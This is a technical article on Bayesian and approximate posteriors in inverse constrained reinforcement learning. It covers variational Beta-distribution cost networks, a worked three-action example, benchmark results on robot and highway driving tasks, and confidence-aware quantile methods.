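# Approximate posteriors over neural cost functions in constraint learning: Beta distributions, flow models and ensembles

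## Inferring constraints, and what a correct posterior says where no expert went

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what is forbidden in a task from the behaviour of experts who follow the rules. Its parent field, reinforcement learning, trains a decision-making program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers can usually write down the reward, such as distance covered or time to the destination, but the rules are harder to specify. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers, who choose their speed and their gap to the car ahead according to traffic, weather and social custom. Nobody has a formula for that gap, but an ICRL method can take recordings of people driving, together with the known reward, and look for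 a rule that explains why they drive as they do given that reward.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The learner trains in a simulator that has no lion, so if it only maximizes reward, it takes the lower bridge. The expert took the upper bridge, and from that detour alone the learner can infer that something is wrong with the lower one, without knowing what.

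There might also be a swamp a mile upstream, where no expert had any reason to go, with or without the lion. The detour gives no information about the swamp, but a learner that returns a single constraint still has to mark it safe or unsafe. A Bayesian learner would instead return a posterior, a distribution over constraints that gives how plausible each candidate is given the demonstrations. In tasks with continuous states and actions, the constraint is usually a neural network, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over such networks. Researchers use something simpler instead, such as a Beta distribution over how far each action is allowed, a flow-based model of trajectories, dropout (switching off network units at random), or several networks trained side by side. To judge whether any of these is right about the swamp, we need to know what the exact posterior would be there.

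### The constrained problem and the learning loop

A constrained Markov decision process is a control problem with states s, actions a, dynamics that produce the next state, and a reward r(s,a), plus a cost c(s,a) ≥ 0 and a budget ε. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ ε,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. With ε = 0 the constraint is hard, and the policy may never incur any cost. A positive ε makes it soft, because the policy can then pass through costly states as long as the expected total stays within the budget.

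ICRL addresses the inverse problem. The learner has the reward and a set D of expert trajectories, and looks for a cost under which an optimal policy would behave as the experts did. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, and that the field fixes the reward to make the problem manageable.

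Fixing it does not make the answer unique. The survey shows three obstacle layouts that each explain the same expert path. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) say that the set of constraints sufficient to explain a demonstration is often infinite. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works with a set of feasible cost functions, and one term in its description of that set depends on the control problem and not on the expert's policy.

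Most neural methods learn the cost through a feasibility φ(s,a), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far action a is allowed in state s. The cost is 1 − φ(s,a), and a network that outputs either quantity is called a cost network. The feasibility of a trajectory τ, written φ(τ), is the product of the feasibilities of its steps, so a single step with φ near 0 rules out the whole trajectory.

The learner trains a policy under the current constraint and collects the trajectories it produces, called nominal trajectories. It then compares these with the expert's, lowers φ where its policy goes and the experts did not, and repeats. In the survey's grid example, the learner starts with no constraint and heads straight for the goal. No expert took that path, so the learner blocks part of it and plans again. After a few rounds, its route matches the expert's.

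Retraining a policy after every change to φ is slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse each batch of nominal trajectories for several updates. They weight every step by the ratio of the new φ to the old, and stop once the old and new policies differ too much. In their tests on a simulated running robot, both the weighting and the early stop appeared to matter. They also set the budget to a very small positive number rather than zero, because the network's output never quite reaches 1 and so every policy has some cost.

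### The likelihood and its gradient

To learn from demonstrations one needs a model of how experts choose. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed theirs from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats experts as noisily optimal. Among the trajectories that the constraint permits, each has a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Anwar and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no permission with the output of a network, and N demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N then have the likelihood

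p(D | φ) = ∏ᵢ exp(r(τᵢ)) φ(τᵢ) / Z(φ)ᴺ, with Z(φ) = ∫ exp(r(τ)) φ(τ) dτ.

The numerator depends only on places where experts went. The demonstrations inform the posterior about other places only through the normalizing term Z, which sums the exponentiated rewards of all trajectories the learner could take. Lowering φ somewhere off the experts' paths raises the likelihood by shrinking Z, and the amount Z shrinks depends on the exponentiated reward of the trajectories that pass through that place. In Scobee and Sastry's equivalent description, the most likely constraint is the one that removes the most probability from unconstrained behaviour while leaving every demonstration possible.

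The gradient follows in two steps. The log-likelihood is

log p(D | φ) = Σᵢ [r(τᵢ) + log φ(τᵢ)] − N log Z(φ),

and the reward term drops out because it has no parameters to learn. For Z, the identity ∇φ = φ ∇log φ gives

∇log Z = ∫ [exp(r(τ)) φ(τ) / Z] ∇log φ(τ) dτ.

The bracket is the probability that a maximum entropy policy, acting under the current constraint, produces τ. The integral is therefore an average over nominal trajectories:

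∇log p(D | φ) = Σᵢ ∇log φ(τᵢ) − N · E_nominal[∇log φ(τ)].

Training raises log φ along expert trajectories and lowers it along nominal ones. These changes cancel where the trajectories coincide, and learning stops when they balance on average. The loop is needed because the average in the formula requires trajectories from a policy that is up to date with the constraint.

All these works acknowledge that the model's weighting of whole trajectories by reward is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are random, it treats chance outcomes as if the expert had chosen them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) uses a causal version of the entropy instead, which lets each action depend only on what the expert could know at the time. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*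 (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) extends the causal version to continuous states and actions.

If all trajectories have the same length, the likelihood also cannot determine the scale of φ, because multiplying φ by a constant everywhere changes the numerator and Zᴺ by the same factor. Demonstrations then fix only the ratios between feasibilities, and the level must come from a prior, a penalty, or an action whose feasibility the learner already knows.

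Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with a prior into the posterior, p(φ | D) ∝ p(D | φ) p(φ), but nobody can evaluate this posterior in continuous spaces because its normalizing constant is an integral over a space of functions. Sampling methods usually avoid such a constant by proposing a candidate and accepting or rejecting it based on a comparison of likelihoods. Here, however, each comparison needs Z(φ) for the new candidate, which essentially means solving a new planning problem under that candidate's constraint. This works on small discrete problems. In a method described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, Papadimitriou and colleagues sample sets of unsafe states and run dynamic programming for each sample, although even a 9-by-9 grid has 2⁸¹ such sets, about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Liu and colleagues call the extension to continuous domains an open problem. The variational Beta method, ensembles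 of cost networks and the other approximations are attempts to solve it.

### Two reasons for an expert's absence

An expert may avoid a state because a constraint forbids it or because its reward is low. Baert and colleagues describe this distinction as the main difference between ICRL and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They say ICRL separates the states no expert visited into constrained ones, which it gives high cost, and unconstrained ones with low reward. This slightly overstates what ICRL can infer. Demonstrations can show that a high-reward state is probably constrained, but not that a low-reward state is unconstrained, since experts would have skipped it either way. Assuming that unvisited low-reward states are unconstrained is often sensible, but a posterior should remain uncertain about whether they are.

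Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, with 100 demonstrations of travel from one bottom corner to the other. The constraints it recovered agreed with the true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the data gave the method no grounds for inferring a rule.

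In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle without marking every cell, because the cells it marked already made the rest unlikely to be visited. So experts' absence from a place can be uninformative either because the place offers poor reward or because it lies behind something else they avoid.

Maximum likelihood alone does not use this difference. If any set of state-action pairs may count as a constraint, the likelihood is highest when everything outside the demonstrations is forbidden, a trivial solution that Scobee and Sastry warn against. They add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit too little. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very lax stopping rule, their method matched the observed behaviour closely but inferred many false constraints. Anwar and colleagues use a penalty that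 pulls φ towards 1.

Over-forbidding of this kind can be easy to miss on the original task. Anwar and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of the region x < −3, and compared their method with a variant of adversarial imitation learning, in which a network learns to tell expert behaviour from the learner's. The two methods did equally well on that task. They then transferred the learned constraints to a point mass with its own reward and to the four-legged robot with two legs disabled. The adversarial variant's constraint still prevented every violation, but the new agents earned less reward than agents with no constraint. Anwar and colleagues conclude that it had blocked too many state-action pairs. Their own constraint let the new agents reach expert-level reward.

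This result, over five random seeds, is evidence about places off the demonstrations, and it favours allowing what the data do not rule out. But the test was easy for that approach. The environment had only one constraint, in a direction the unconstrained robot tended to go, so permitting everything else was correct by construction. The demonstrations would not have revealed a second forbidden zone in a corner with no reward, and wherever the penalty had any effect there, it would have pushed the estimate towards "allowed".

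Forbidding everything unknown can leave a robot with no plan. Chou and colleagues describe earlier planners that required safety under every constraint consistent with the data, and observe that the region safe under all of them can be tiny or disconnected. Their alternative is to compute an exact belief over constraints, which is possible when the problem is small enough. They describe the unsafe region as a union of boxes and find all box positions under which the demonstrations are locally optimal. The belief is then the prior restricted to those positions and rescaled. In their illustration, one demonstration and two safe states leave the upper edges of a single box undetermined, and the belief keeps the shape of the prior across the consistent positions. Their likelihood is all-or-nothing, so unlike the maximum entropy likelihood, it cannot treat avoiding a shortcut as stronger evidence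 of a constraint when the shortcut is more tempting.

These cases suggest dividing the state-action space into three regions by who visited them. Experts acted in the demonstrated region, so φ should be high there. The learner-visited region is where only the learner's policy went during training. Training for reward led the policy there, but the experts stayed away despite that reward, so φ should usually be low, with a fairly narrow posterior. Neither went to the unvisited region, and the survey by Liu and colleagues locates epistemic uncertainty in exactly this region, outside both the expert and the nominal data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, so it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, whereas randomness in the environment does not.

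### Three actions, ten choices

For a problem with one decision, we can compute the exact posterior by hand. An expert chooses among three actions, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 2 and −5. The learner knows A is feasible, so φ(A) = 1, which also fixes the scale. The expert picks A ten times out of ten. The unknown feasibilities of B and C are b and c, which have independent uniform priors between 0 and 1, each with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.289.

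Under the maximum entropy model the chance of choosing A once is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e²b + e⁻⁵c) = 1 / (1 + 7.389b + 0.0067c).

With flat priors, the posterior density is proportional to the tenth power of this, (1 + 7.389b + 0.0067c)⁻¹⁰.

For B, we can first drop the small term in c and write k for 7.389. Substituting u = 1 + kb turns each integral into a sum of powers of u, and the upper limit contributes almost nothing, since 8.389⁻⁹ is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The normalizing constant is 1/(9k), the mean is 1/(8k) = 0.0169, and the mean square is 1/(28k²) = 0.000654. Subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of 0.000368 and a standard deviation of 0.019. Restoring the term in c changes the mean only from 0.01692 to 0.01697.

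Integrating out b leaves a density for C proportional to (1 + 0.0067c)⁻⁹, which falls from 1 at c = 0 to 0.941 at c = 1. This is almost a straight line with a slope of −0.06, so it lowers the mean from the uniform distribution's 0.5 by 0.06/12, or 0.005, to 0.495. The standard deviation is still 0.289.

| Action | Reward | Times chosen | Posterior mean of φ | Standard deviation | Learner's choices when b = c = 0.5 |
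|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 1 (given) | none | 21% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 79% |
| C | −5 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.289 | 0.07% |

Comparing likelihoods at the extremes provides a check that needs no integration. If B were fully feasible and C infeasible, the probability of ten straight choices of A would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If both were infeasible, it would be 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1.7 billion to one against B being feasible. If C were fully feasible and B infeasible, the probability would be 0.935, so the choices are almost no evidence against C being feasible.

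The expert ignored B and C equally often, and they differ only in reward. The last column of the table shows how this affects training. With both feasibilities starting at 0.5, the learner chooses B about four times in five. Nominal samples of B accumulate with no expert samples to offset them, and the gradient drives b down, as it would in the learner-visited region. C turns up less than once in a thousand choices, so a batch of a hundred nominal samples has a 93% chance of containing none. The exact gradient on b is e⁷ (roughly 1,100) times the gradient on c, whatever the current values. C therefore behaves like the unvisited region, because the likelihood hardly affects c and the training data hardly ever include C.

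A point estimate cannot express this. The likelihood rises whenever b or c falls, so its maximum puts both at exactly 0, which is Scobee and Sastry's trivial solution. If we subtract a penalty of δ(1 − φ) for each action from the average log-likelihood, similar to but simpler than the penalty Anwar and colleagues use, the estimate for B stays at 0 for any δ below 2.1. The estimate for C jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as δ passes 0.0067. The engineer's choice of δ therefore decides whether C is wholly forbidden or wholly allowed, and neither estimate indicates any uncertainty.

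More demonstrations would eventually resolve the uncertainty about C, as they should if it is epistemic. After 100 straight choices of A, the posterior mean for C is still about 0.445, and after 1,000 it has dropped to about 0.15. These figures also depend on how strictly the experts pursue reward. If they pursued it more strictly, their avoidance of B would be even stronger evidence of a constraint, while their avoidance of C would be even less informative.

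The example treats b and c as unrelated, but a cost network produces both from the same weights. If C closely resembles B, a correct posterior may well lower C's feasibility too, provided the prior links the two. "Near the prior" then means near what the prior implies once the learner knows about B. If the prior has no such link, an approximation that can be trusted away from the demonstrations should give B a feasibility near 0.02 with a narrow spread, and C a feasibility near 0.5 with a spread close to 0.29.

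## A Beta distribution over the feasibility of each state and action

A Beta distribution can express both of those answers. It covers numbers between 0 and 1 and has two positive parameters, α and β, with a density proportional to φᵅ⁻¹(1 − φ)ᵝ⁻¹. Its mean m is α/(α + β), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1). The ratio of the parameters sets the mean, and for a given mean their sum sets the width. The sum behaves like a number of observations, so statisticians call it a pseudo-count. Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, is almost exactly the posterior for action C, and Beta(0.75, 43.5) matches the mean and standard deviation of the posterior for action B.

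Liu and colleagues published variational ICRL, a neural method built on this distribution, together with their benchmark. Their cost network outputs α and β for each state and action instead of a single feasibility value. A single value of 0.5 could mean that an action is half allowed, or that the learner has no evidence about it. Two parameters can separate these cases. Beta(100, 100) and Beta(1, 1) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.035 and 0.289. It is harder to ensure that training produces the wide distribution where the learner lacks evidence.

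### From a state and an action to a cost

The cost network has three hidden layers of 64 units. It takes s and a as input and outputs two numbers, which may be negative. The softplus function, log(1 + eᶠ), turns each output f into a positive parameter, α or β. Softplus is close to f when f is large, and close to 0 when f is very negative. If both outputs start at 0, α and β start at log 2, about 0.69, which gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If training moves the outputs to 3 and 0, α becomes 3.05, the mean rises to 0.81 and the standard deviation falls to 0.18.

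The method then draws a feasibility φ at random from Beta(α, β) and gives the policy a cost of 1 − φ. The policy learns with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a cost penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. PPO improves a policy in small steps by limiting how much each update can gain from changing an action's probability. The Lagrangian part subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ when the average cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, so a policy that keeps visiting state-action pairs with low feasibility receives a growing penalty until it avoids them.

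As in other ICRL methods, the constraint update then compares nominal and expert trajectories, but it has to adjust α and β, which affect φ only through a random draw. The usual solution is to write the draw as a smooth function of the parameters and separate noise. When α = 1, a draw from Beta(1, β) can be written as 1 − u^(1/β), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The derivative of this expression with respect to β is the rate at which the sampled feasibility changes with β when u is fixed. PyTorch supports differentiable draws of this kind for Beta distributions in general.

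### The bound that training maximizes

Variational inference replaces a posterior that nobody can compute with the closest member of a simpler family. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions q and p it is the average of log q − log p under q, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Writing q(φ) for the approximation and expanding the posterior with Bayes' rule gives

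KL(q(φ) ‖ p(φ | D)) = E_q[log q(φ) − log p(D | φ) − log p(φ)] + log p(D).

The last term is the logarithm of the intractable normalizing constant. It does not depend on q, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing

E_q[log p(D | φ)] − KL(q(φ) ‖ p(φ)).

This quantity is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log p(D). Its first term rewards feasibilities that explain the demonstrations, and its second penalizes distance from the prior. The first term still contains Z(φ), but the method estimates its gradient from nominal trajectories, as the point-estimate methods do, which avoids solving a new planning problem for every candidate.

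When both distributions are Betas, the penalty has a closed form. For an approximation Beta(α, β) and a prior Beta(α⁰, β⁰) it is

log[Γ(α + β) / Γ(α⁰ + β⁰)] + log[Γ(α⁰)Γ(β⁰) / (Γ(α)Γ(β))] + (α − α⁰)[ψ(α) − ψ(α + β)] + (β − β⁰)[ψ(β) − ψ(α + β)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. The table gives the penalty for a few distributions when the prior is uniform.

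| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalty against a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.289 | 0 |
| Beta(0.69, 0.69) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.50 | 0.109 | 0.80 |
| Beta(100, 100) | 0.50 | 0.035 | 1.93 |
| Beta(11, 1) | 0.92 | 0.077 | 1.49 |
| Beta(1, 58) | 0.017 | 0.017 | 3.08 |

Four of the six rows have the same mean but different penalties, so the formula penalises narrowness as well as a shifted mean. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement on Anwar and colleagues' penalty, which acts on the feasibility alone and ignores its spread. The older penalty also always pulls φ towards 1, whereas a uniform prior favours neither "allowed" nor "forbidden". To favour "allowed", the prior would need α⁰ larger than β⁰, as in Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 0.9.

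Liu and colleagues' summary of settings omits the values of α⁰ and β⁰, the activation function in the hidden layers, and the scaling of the inputs. They refer readers to their published configurations for more detail. All of these settings affect the stated uncertainty. The penalty pulls the Beta distribution toward the prior set by α⁰ and β⁰, and the activation and scaling help determine how α and β change as the inputs move away from the data.

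### A penalty summed over the data

The penalty in the evidence lower bound compares two distributions over whole feasibility functions. Suppose there were finitely many state-action pairs, each with its own independent Beta. The penalty would then be the sum of the closed-form expression over every pair in the space, with each pair counted once. In a continuous space there are infinitely many pairs. Liu and colleagues therefore sum over the pairs in the dataset, which also makes the gradient easy to compute on small batches:

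KL(q(φ | D) ‖ p(φ)) ≈ Σ_{(s,a) ∈ D} KL(q(φ | s,a) ‖ p(φ)).

No term in this sum refers to a pair outside the dataset. The three actions from the worked example show why that matters. Variational inference handles this small problem well with the full penalty, which has one term per unknown action. With a uniform prior, the best Beta for B among those with α = 1 has β slightly above 60. Its mean and standard deviation are both about 0.016, compared with exact values of 0.017 and 0.019. The best Beta for C is almost uniform, as it should be.

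Without the penalty term for C, only the likelihood affects C. The likelihood improves whenever c falls, so the best distribution puts all its mass at 0, which means complete certainty that C is forbidden, on almost no evidence. The gradient toward 0 is so much weaker than the gradient on B that a real training run would probably never reach that point. The initial weights and the updates for other actions would instead determine C's output, which might be close to the prior, though the objective would not keep it there.

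A neural network shares its weights across state-action pairs, so a penalty at one pair can affect its neighbours. If the network generalizes smoothly, some of the pull towards the prior will reach nearby unvisited states. The formula does not control the reach or direction of this influence, because a weight change that lowers α at one input may raise it at another.

The penalty also depends on which pairs are in the dataset. In the benchmark paper, the likelihood uses a symbol for the expert demonstrations, but the penalty sum uses a plain D, which the paper doesn't define separately. The later survey by Liu and colleagues defines the training data as the expert and nominal trajectories together. Under that definition, B has penalty terms for as long as the learner keeps trying it. If D contained only expert pairs, the penalty would be missing from the learner-visited region as well as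 the unvisited one, and the best distribution for B would also be complete certainty at 0.

Summing over data has another effect, at the pairs that the dataset does contain. The prior should count once however often experts visit a place, but the sum counts it once per visit. Consider a pair that experts visited n times and the current policy never visits, and ignore its small effect on Z. Each visit multiplies the likelihood by φ, so with a uniform prior the exact posterior is Beta(n + 1, 1). Its mean is 0.92 after ten visits and 0.999 after a thousand. With the summed penalty, the objective for this pair is

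n · E_q[log φ] − n · KL(q ‖ uniform).

The factor n does not affect which q is best, so the optimum is Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24, after one visit or a thousand. The same holds for the whole objective. If we duplicate every expert and nominal trajectory, the log-likelihood and the penalty both double, and the best α and β stay the same.

Under this objective, more demonstrations of the same kind do not reduce the epistemic uncertainty. An implementation could correct this by giving the penalty a weight that falls as the dataset grows, but the published formula has no such weight. This argument is based on the formula alone. Measuring α + β on datasets of different sizes would show how well it holds in practice.

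The method also draws φ separately for each state-action pair, so it can greatly understate the uncertainty about a whole trajectory even when the distribution at each step is suitably wide. Suppose the network correctly outputs Beta(1, 1) everywhere in the swamp. A route that spends 1,000 steps there then has an average total cost of 500, with a standard deviation of only 9, because the independent errors mostly cancel. But a swamp is likely to be allowed or forbidden as a whole. If one unknown feasibility applied to all 1,000 steps, the standard deviation would be 289.

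### More than two categories

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to K categories. It is a distribution over lists of shares p₁, …, p_K that add up to 1, and it has one positive parameter αₖ for each category. If A is the sum of the parameters, category k has a mean share mₖ = αₖ/A with variance mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(A + 1). The Beta is the case K = 2. To use a Dirichlet in variational ICRL, the network would need K outputs, each followed by a softplus, and the penalty would become

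log[Γ(A) / Γ(A⁰)] + Σₖ log[Γ(αₖ⁰) / Γ(αₖ)] + Σₖ (αₖ − αₖ⁰)[ψ(αₖ) − ψ(A)],

where the superscript 0 again marks the prior.

An engineer might use three categories to separate actions that are allowed, discouraged and forbidden, with costs of 0, 0.5 and 1, but demonstrations may not be enough to estimate the probability of each. The likelihood depends only on the feasibility of each state-action pair, which here would be the probability that the action is allowed plus half the probability that it is discouraged. An action that is certainly discouraged has a feasibility of 0.5, and so does one that is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. Both cases give the same likelihood, so only the prior can distinguish them. The extra category would only be useful with further information, such as labels from the experts.

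The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 18 ICRL methods and describes none of them as using a Dirichlet distribution. Variational ICRL takes its penalty formula from work on Dirichlet variational autoencoders, which compress data into a small set of proportions, but it uses only the two-category version. On this evidence, the Dirichlet extension is mathematically straightforward but has no published results in constraint learning.

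### The benchmark

To test their method against earlier ones, Liu and colleagues built five robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and two driving tasks. Each robot task puts part of the x-axis off limits. The Half-Cheetah, Walker and Ant must stay above x = −3, and the Swimmer must stay below x = 0.5. In the Biased Pendulum task, a cart balances a pole and earns ten times as much reward per step to the left of −0.01 as to the right of 0, but it must stay to the right of −0.015. The best policy therefore keeps the cart in a strip only 0.005 wide.

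The driving tasks use 3,041 short scenarios from recordings of traffic on German highways. The learner controls one car while the others follow the recordings. Its car must stay below 40 metres per second in one task and at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the second. Stricter limits were unworkable because many recorded cars start above 35 metres per second, and a controller that had to keep a 60-metre gap often drove off the road to do so.

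Liu and colleagues generated the demonstrations by training PPO-Lagrangian agents with access to the true constraint, recording their trajectories and discarding those that broke it. They did not use human demonstrations because these would give no correct answer to compare against. They scored the policy that each ICRL method produced by its violation rate, which is the share of trajectories that break the true constraint, and its feasible reward, which is the reward collected before any violation.

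The designers chose the limits by experiment so that an agent unaware of them would tend to break them to gain reward. This makes the tasks informative about the region the learner visits, but the scores provide little information about the region it doesn't visit, since a policy could score perfectly even if its cost network were entirely wrong there.

### Results against a point estimate

The most useful comparison is with the maximum entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, which produces a point estimate and uses the same policy optimizer in these experiments. The robot results come from five random seeds and the driving results from three. Liu and colleagues give the number of test runs as 100 in their main results and 50 in the appendix.

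| Task | Violations, Beta | Violations, point estimate | Feasible reward, Beta | Feasible reward, point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0% | 40% | 3,806 | 3,025 |
| Ant | 2% | 0% | 13,670 | 8,546 |
| Pendulum | 39% | 73% | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Walker | 7% | 19% | 93 | 127 |
| Swimmer | 59% | 88% | 191 | 64 |
| Highway, speed limit | 24% | 31% | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Highway, minimum gap | 31% | 41% | 4.6 | 2.2 |

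The Beta method had fewer violations in six of the seven tasks and more feasible reward in five. On Half-Cheetah, it eliminated violations and increased reward by a quarter. On Walker, it violated the constraint less often but earned about a quarter less reward, and its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 94 around a mean of 93. On Swimmer, it did much better than the point estimate, but its policy still entered the forbidden region in more than half of the trajectories.

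The benchmark also included a method that trains an ordinary classifier to tell expert behaviour from the learner's, and an adversarial method that subtracts a penalty directly from the reward. On Swimmer, the adversarial method earned three times as much reward as the Beta method, with fewer violations. On the highway, it had the lowest violation rates, 14% and 19%, but its car frequently left the road, so its rewards were about −19 and −17. Liu and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently best.

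They tested the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results without assuming a normal distribution. They ran it separately on each training seed's test runs and averaged the p-values. This can show that two trained policies behave differently, but it is weaker evidence that the training methods differ, because each seed produces a new policy and there were only three or five seeds. On Half-Cheetah and Pendulum, the gaps in violations are large enough that this may not matter much. The driving gaps of 7 and 10 percentage points, from three seeds, are less certain.

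Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to uncertainty, arguing that the agent has to satisfy all the sampled constraints, which makes its policy conservative. But the optimization problem they state limits an expected cost, and the expected value of 1 − φ is β/(α + β). This depends only on the ratio of α to β, so the constraint is the same under Beta(1, 1) as under Beta(100, 100). The same holds for the cost they define over whole trajectories, 1 minus the product of the feasibilities, because the expected product of independent draws is the product of their means.

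The width of the Beta distribution could still matter indirectly. Sampling the costs makes the updates to the policy and to λ noisier, and the KL penalty changes the mean feasibility as well as the spread. Any of these changes might explain the lower violation rates, and the published comparison doesn't separate them. The results are therefore stronger evidence that variational ICRL is a good way to train policies than that its explanation of why it works is correct. Running the same network with the mean cost instead of a sampled one would show how much the sampling contributes.

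### Rule-breaking experts, noise and two rules at once

Real demonstrations contain mistakes, so Liu and colleagues also made the experts act at random some of the time, generating datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories included a violation. Every method got worse as the share rose, especially the classifier and the adversarial method. The point estimate was the most robust, but it also got much worse at 80%.

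The method did not perform best here, even though it was designed for uncertainty. Its Beta distribution describes uncertainty about the constraint, but the likelihood still assumes that experts obey the constraint. Under that likelihood, a trajectory through a state with φ near 0 is almost impossible, so a single violating demonstration is strong evidence that the state is allowed. Accounting for expert mistakes would require a separate probability that an expert violates the constraint.

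Random disturbances to the robots' movements did less harm. The methods mostly worked under small disturbances and began to fail once the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. Under moderate noise, the point estimate and the classifier inferred stricter constraints and violated the true constraint less often. In a highway task that combined the speed limit with the minimum gap, violation rates were about the same as in the separate tasks, but rewards were considerably lower.

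### Good policies with the wrong constraint

In the robot and driving tasks, a low violation rate serves as indirect evidence that the learned constraint is correct. On a 7-by-7 grid with four layouts of forbidden cells, Liu and colleagues could compare the recovered and true constraints directly by plotting them side by side. The Beta method, the point estimate and the classifier mostly learned policies that matched the expert's well, but the constraints they recovered differed substantially from the true ones and were too large in most layouts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalties meant to keep constraints small had limited effect.

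Policy scores on the original task can hide this kind of over-forbidding. If the Beta network marked cells as forbidden without evidence, its distributions over their feasibility could have been wide or narrow. Wide distributions would at least let the user see that the network was uncertain, but a map of forbidden cells does not show how wide they were.

Liu and colleagues score policies but never test whether the width of the posterior is right. They could test this in their environments, where the true constraint is known for every state and action, including those that no trajectory reached. One test would compare the mean feasibility with the truth separately in the demonstrated, learner-visited and unvisited regions, and check whether the mean is wrong more often where the Beta is wide. Plots in the appendix show how much the sampled costs scatter at each robot position, next to a histogram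 of where the robot went during testing, but no figure relates that scatter to the size of the error.

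## Reading the Beta distribution at a chosen confidence level

In variational ICRL the constraint on the policy depends only on the mean feasibility, so a wide Beta and a narrow one with the same mean impose the same limit. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the width count. The user names a confidence level λ, say 90%, and the method replaces the mean with a lower value that the true feasibility should exceed with 90% probability. For a car, the learned following distance should then have a 90% chance of being at least as long as the shortest safe gap. (The paper's own version of this example has the inequality the wrong way round, and would let the car follow too closely.)

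### Eight judgments of one lane change

The method attaches a Beta distribution to a whole trajectory τ. Subramanian and colleagues interpret φ(τ) as the fraction of people who would judge τ safe. φ(τ) can be a product of per-step feasibilities, as in earlier methods, but need not be.

Suppose a driver changes lanes, and eight people watch the recording and all call it safe. We start with a uniform Beta(1, 1) over the fraction φ. Each "safe" adds 1 to α and each "unsafe" would add 1 to β, so we end with Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 0.9. Under Beta(9, 1), the probability that φ lies below x is x⁹. The 10% quantile therefore solves x⁹ = 0.1, which gives x = 0.774. A method that uses the mean assigns this lane change a cost of 0.1, while one that uses the 10% quantile, for 90% confidence, assigns 0.226.

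More judgments would narrow the gap. If 89 people had said "safe" and nine "unsafe", the distribution would be Beta(90, 10), with the same mean of 0.9 but a 10% quantile of about 0.86. Subramanian and colleagues want demonstrations to have the same effect, so that more data allows a looser constraint at a fixed confidence level.

They give two reasons for choosing the Beta. It covers exactly the interval from 0 to 1, and it is the standard way to describe an unknown proportion after a series of yes-or-no trials, since α − 1 and β − 1 act as counts of the two outcomes. The second reason is stronger, because many other distributions cover the same interval. But it assumes that somebody has judged trajectories. The demonstrations in ICRL contain only trajectories that experts chose, and none that an observer labelled unsafe, so a neural network has to supply the counts.

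### From demonstrations to a loss

The inputs are the known reward, a set D of N expert trajectories that the method assumes to be optimal, and λ. To evaluate a trajectory τ, the network compares it with every expert trajectory in turn. Each comparison uses the same encoder, a small transformer, which outputs two numbers between 0 and 1. These are fractional counts, one for feasible and one for infeasible. If we add them up over the N experts and start from the uniform distribution, as the count interpretation implies, then

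α = 1 + Σᵢ aᵢ and β = 1 + Σᵢ bᵢ,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the outputs for expert i. The feasibility that the method uses, φ*(τ), is the (1 − λ) quantile of Beta(α, β).

The loss is the maximum entropy likelihood with φ* in place of φ. Training adjusts the encoder's weights w to maximize

∏ᵢ exp(r(τᵢ)) φ*(τᵢ) / Z(w)ᴺ,

where Z(w) again sums exp(r(τ)) φ*(τ) over all trajectories. The quantile of a Beta has no closed form, so the implementation looks it up in a table with steps of 0.001 and estimates its gradient by changing the weights by 0.002 and measuring the difference. For Z it reuses older trajectories with the reweighting of Anwar and colleagues.

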